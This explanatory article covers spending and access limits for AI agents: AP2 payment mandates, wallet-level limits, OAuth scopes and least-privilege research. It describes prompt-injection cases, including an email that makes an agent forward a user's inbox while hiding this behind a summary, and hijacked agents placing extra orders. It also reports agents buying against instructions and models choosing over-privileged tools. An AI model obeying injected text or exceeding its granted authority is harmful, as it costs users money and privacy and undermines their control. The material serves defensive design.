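A user who is present when the agent is ready to buy can approve the exact purchase. Otherwise, the user signs open mandates beforehand. These set conditions for a purchase the agent hasn't found yet. In AP2's example, a user wants two concert tickets near the main stage, for at most $1,000, as soon as they become available. When the agent finds suitable tickets, it signs closed mandates for that specific purchase and presents both sets of mandates together.

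| Condition | What it limits |
|---|---|
| Line items | Which products the agent may buy, and how many |
| Allowed merchants | Where the agent may buy them |
| Amount range | The size of one payment |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may use the same mandate |
| Budget | The total of repeated payments |
| Execution date | When the payment may happen |

The product and merchant lists limit the type of action. The amount range caps the size of each action and can also set a minimum, and the budget caps the total across actions.

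The amount range is in cents, but the documentation's sample budget of 1000.00 appears to be in dollars. A developer who assumed the budget was also in cents and entered 20000 for $200 would allow $20,000 in spending. Citigroup's trader made a similar mistake by typing a dollar value into a field for the number of units.

### A $199 purchase

The documentation's main example is an order for one pair of gold sneakers in a particular size. The user allows one merchant, a price of up to $200 and one hour to complete the purchase.

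1. The agent drafts open mandates from the user's request.
2. A program that may not use a language model shows them to the user. The user confirms, for example with a fingerprint, and the program signs the mandates.
3. The agent finds the sneakers for $199, and the merchant signs a description of the order.
4. The agent signs closed mandates for that order. The credential provider checks the signatures, the payee and the amount, then releases a payment token.
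5. The merchant checks that the order contains the right product and quantity.
6. The merchant's payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order and takes the payment.

Ordinary software must make all these checks, even if the merchant also uses an AI agent. If it finds a condition it doesn't recognize, it must treat the condition as unmet. An order for $201 would exceed the $200 cap and fail at step 4, whatever the model decided. But the agent drafts the conditions, so a mistake in the draft will take effect if the user approves it without reading carefully.

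The agent has little authority in this example. It can decide whether and when to buy the sneakers, but the merchant sets the price. The cap also doesn't ensure a good price, since it permits $199 even if the sneakers usually sell for $150.

### Limits outside the agent

Fireblocks, a company that holds digital currency for businesses, offers an agent that pays for online services automatically. According to its documentation, the agent "enforces no spending limit of its own". The agent can check that its account holds enough money, but developers can turn this check off. If the account has enough money, the agent pays whatever the merchant charges.

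Fireblocks enforces the actual limits on its own systems. The agent never holds the key that authorizes payments, so it must send each one to Fireblocks for signing. The limits therefore still apply even if an attacker takes over the computer that runs the agent.

| Where the limit is | What enforces it | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's instructions | The model's own compliance | The model makes a mistake or follows malicious text |
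| The agent's software | Code that runs beside the model | An attacker takes over the computer, or a developer turns off the check |
| The wallet's balance | The wallet can't pay out more than it holds | Someone puts in too much money or refills it too often |
| Rules at the wallet or card company | The company refuses the payment | Someone sets a rule wrongly or loosens it |
| An AP2 mandate | The credential provider and the merchant | The user approves conditions that are too loose |

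Fireblocks recommends combining several limits. Suppose an agent can spend up to $1 per payment and $20 per day, from a wallet that the company refills to $100 each week. A malfunctioning agent could make 20 payments of $1 a day and would empty the wallet on the fifth day. If an administrator had mistakenly set the daily limit to $2,000, the company would still lose no more than $100 before the next refill. Fireblocks also advises requiring two people to approve any change to the rules, which guards against unapproved increases like those Citigroup's traders made.

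Spending limits in an agent's instructions are weaker than limits enforced by a payment system, as the overspending in the betting experiments showed. But instructions can include preferences that a payment system can't check, such as seats near the stage.

### What an amount cap misses

Luitel (2026), in *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent orders one anyway. The retailer accepts the order because the user gave the agent access to the account weeks earlier, and the instruction not to buy never leaves the AI company's systems.

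A $30 cap would have kept the loss small, but it would not have prevented this purchase, because the agent chose the wrong type of action. A retailer that required an AP2 mandate would have refused the order, since the user never signed one.

A cap also doesn't prevent an agent from buying the wrong item within budget. AP2's line items address this by listing the acceptable products. This works well for a particular pair of sneakers but less well for concert seats near the stage, because someone would have to list every seat that qualifies. A merchant unsure what the user wants can ask the user to confirm. AP2's designers accept that malicious text may still lead an agent to make a poor purchase, and rely on the conditions on the purchase to limit the damage.

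Several purchases that are each within the limit can also add up to more than the user meant to spend. A user who sets a $200 amount range for a pair of sneakers expects one purchase, but a hijacked agent might sign five $199 orders, totaling $995, before any of them went through. AP2 makes the agent's own software responsible for preventing this. Credential providers and payment networks may reject the extra orders but don't have to. This is a weakness because AP2 otherwise treats agents as possible attackers. Developers can reduce the risk by keeping the agent's signing key in ordinary code that refuses to sign a second order.

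For repeated payments, the budget condition closes this gap if whoever checks it keeps a running total. But that total covers only one mandate, so a user who signs five mandates with budgets of $1,000 each has allowed up to $5,000 in spending.

### The AI AGENT Act

Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) on July 21, 2026. According to Luitel, the bill would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records of what they do. It would also direct the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to identify or develop ways to verify that a user authorized an agent.

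These provisions would make disputes easier to settle, but they wouldn't restrict what an agent may buy or how much it may spend. They also wouldn't expressly require records linking the user's instruction to the retailer's order and the payment. AP2 partly provides that link, but it doesn't determine who bears the loss from an unwanted purchase. The bill will lapse unless it becomes law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

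### Why access is not a number

Many apps access online accounts through OAuth, a standard that lets users grant access without sharing a password. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) explains that an app receives a token with one or more scopes. A scope is permission for a set of operations, such as listing messages or deleting files.

The principle of least privilege is to give a person or program only the access a job requires. General-purpose agents make this difficult, according to *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026), because their tasks vary widely and they choose their tools as they work.

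Applying the principle also requires deciding which of two grants is smaller. Amounts of money always have an order, but sets of permissions often don't. Grant A is clearly smaller than grant B only if B allows everything that A allows and something more:

A ⊂ B

Access permissions can only partly be ranked by size. Suppose an agent could have any combination of three permissions, to read, send and delete email. Permission to read is a smaller grant than permission to read and send, because the second includes the first. Permission to read and permission to delete cannot be ranked this way, because neither includes the other. The three permissions make eight possible grants, counting the empty one, and 19 of the 28 pairs of grants can be ranked. With ten separate permissions, only 11% of the pairs can be.

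Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, measured how often a task has more than one minimal grant, meaning a set of permissions that is enough for the task and contains no smaller set that would also be enough. Xu built the tasks from groups of related operations in Google and Microsoft services, using the companies' published tables of the permissions that allow each operation. About 30–33% of the tasks for Microsoft Graph, which gives apps access to Microsoft's online services, had two or more minimal grants and no way to rank them. For Google's services, the figure was 3.2%. These rates might differ for the tasks people actually give agents.

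For example, an agent that needs basic information about a project in BigQuery, Google's data analysis service, could use either of two permissions.

| | Full BigQuery access | Read-only Google Cloud access |
|---|---|---|
| Operations allowed | 286 | 565 |
| Operations that change something (Xu's estimate) | 144 | 61 |
| Services reached | 10 | 27 |

A company worried about damaged data would prefer the read-only permission, while one worried about leaks might prefer the one that reaches fewer services.

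Some systems still use a number to represent access. Microsoft, for example, gives nearly every permission a privilege level from 1 to 4. In one of Xu's tasks, two competing permissions both had level 4, although one gave access to 355 operations and the other to 11. Xu also compared grants by the number of operations, changes and services they covered, and by their access to administrative functions. In 16–29% of the pairs in which neither grant contained the other, two of these measures ranked the grants in opposite orders.

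The exposure hypothesis is especially hard to test for access permissions. Comparing the exposure of an agent that can read everything with that of one that can delete a few files requires a subjective judgment about how much worse a leak is than a deletion.

### An email agent

Permissions can also be more dangerous in combination than separately. Suppose an agent can communicate only through the email account it manages for someone, and a malicious message takes control of the agent.

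| Permissions | What the agent could do |
|---|---|
| Read | See private messages but not pass them on |
| Send | Write to anyone in the user's name, but without seeing the mailbox |
| Read and send | Forward the whole mailbox to a stranger |
| Read and draft | Write a harmful message, which a person would have to send |
| Delete | Destroy messages, possibly for good |

Two $50 refunds cost the same together as they do separately, but an agent that can both read and send email can leak information that it couldn't leak with either permission alone. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which a user asks an agent to summarize recent emails, one of which contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. The agent forwards the inbox and then delivers the summary, so the user may not notice anything wrong.

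*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how permissions held by different agents in a company can combine. If one agent can read customer records and pass them to another that can send email, the two together can leak the records. In *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, Noyan proposes rules that forbid particular combinations of permissions, in addition to limits based on each agent's role.

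Limits on size can make a permission safer. Progent, Shi and colleagues' system, checks both the tool an agent calls and the values it supplies. Progent can let an agent read only the 20 most recent emails, which caps the size of a leak, and send messages only to a named recipient, which restricts where they go. MiniScope checks only permissions, so once the user lets an agent send email, MiniScope can't prevent the agent from writing to the wrong person.

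*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several frameworks for building agents. The frameworks restricted which tools an agent could use but didn't, by default, check whether each call was authorized. A developer who gave an agent a refund tool would therefore have to add a separate cap on the refund amount.

### How often agents have too much access

Companies often request more access for their agents than the agents use. Zhu and colleagues examined nine connectors, which link ChatGPT or Claude to other services, and found that six requested too much access. The table shows how many operations the requested permissions allowed and how many the smallest sufficient permissions would have allowed.

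| Service | ChatGPT, requested | ChatGPT, sufficient | Claude, requested | Claude, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail | 50 | 32 | 32 | 32 |
| Google Calendar | 12 | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Google file storage | 27 | 27 | 45 | 27 |
| Notion | 32 | 13 | 32 | 29 |
| Dropbox | 44 | 25 | – | – |

The counts understate the difference for Gmail and Google Calendar. ChatGPT's connectors advertised read-only features, but their permissions also allowed changing and deleting emails and events. The companies may have changed these connectors since the study came out in December 2025.

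Agents also choose more powerful tools than they need. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026), in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, gave 11 models 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three limited-privilege tools and three higher-privilege ones, any of which could complete it. Six of the models used a higher-privilege tool in over 30% of tasks before they had tried all the limited ones. The rate was 65% for Qwen3-8B, a small open model, and under 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

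The limited tools sometimes failed with temporary errors, which made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 started with a more powerful tool in only 5 tasks, but switched to one in 13 tasks after trying one limited tool and in 35 after trying two.

The study also allows a rough comparison of type and size. In some tasks, the more powerful tools used administrator authority or skipped a safety check, which changes the kind of action. In others, they affected more users or systems, which changes its breadth. All 11 models overreached less often in the breadth tasks than in those about administrator authority. Qwen3.5-397B, for example, overreached in 13% of the breadth tasks and 42% of the administrator tasks. This is some evidence that models misuse the freedom to choose an action more readily than the freedom to set its size, but the tasks weren't designed to be equally tempting or equally harmful.

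Showing agents the privilege level of each tool only partly stops them from choosing tools with more privilege than they need. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on the same 544 tasks. Showing privilege levels reduced over-privileged choices by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant information in the same format did not. But on most models, showing the levels mainly delayed the switch to a more powerful tool. Combining them with an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best case, the share of tasks that a model completed without a risky tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%.

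Xu found that even models that avoid unnecessary permissions may not choose the safest grant. Six models chose from lists of sufficient grants, some of them larger than necessary. In 99.0% of 1,708 decisions, they picked a grant that didn't contain a smaller sufficient one. But in 22.1% of decisions, another option was at least as good on all four of Xu's measures and better on at least one. A benchmark that checks only for unnecessary permissions would miss most of these cases.

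A configuration error can also widen access without anyone granting it. Yang and colleagues mention developers' reports of apps, built with AI coding tools, that exposed users' private files through misconfigured storage. Reviewing the permissions people meant to grant wouldn't reveal this access, so companies also need to test what an agent can actually reach.

### What narrower access costs

Narrow permissions can stop an agent from finishing legitimate work. In one of Zhu and colleagues' examples, a user asks an agent to answer an email, and the email tells the agent to delete it afterward. The agent then asks for permission to send and delete messages in a single request. If the user refuses, the agent can't delete the email, but it can't send the reply either. Asking for the two permissions separately would let the user approve only the reply.

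Shi and colleagues found that well-chosen limits need not greatly reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. In Progent, a language model writes rules for each task and updates them as the agent learns more. Ordinary software then checks whether each update would widen the agent's access. On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data, Progent reduced successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little or no loss in completed tasks. It achieved this even though the test automatically approved every request for wider access. When a person reviewed the requests, no attacks succeeded.

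With a simpler defense, which removed whole tools before the agent started, the agent completed fewer tasks and more attacks got through than with Progent. That defense could only block a tool entirely or allow every use of it. Keeping Progent's rules fixed from the start of a task also worked less well than letting them change, since an agent may not know what access it needs until it has read the first message. Only 6% of the updates widened access, so a person would have had few of those to review.

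Asking for approval also takes the user's time. Zhu and colleagues simulated three months of Gmail use and found that users had to confirm 18–60% of requests, depending on how cautious the user was. For one simulated user, approving each operation separately required about four times as many confirmations as approving groups of related operations. Frequent requests may also lead people to approve everything without reading, which would make a hard limit more like the warnings that Citigroup's trader dismissed. For such reasons, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring wrongly refused actions and the burden on users as well as the attacks a system prevents.

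In Xu's test of 23,448 simulated sequences of operations in Google's services, requesting access one step at a time rarely gave an agent more than necessary. Taking the narrowest available grant at each step produced the smallest grant for the whole sequence in about 99% of cases. Even taking the widest of the minimal grants at each step exceeded that smallest grant in only 5.5% of cases. Google's permissions are finer than Microsoft's, so the result may not hold for services with broader permissions.
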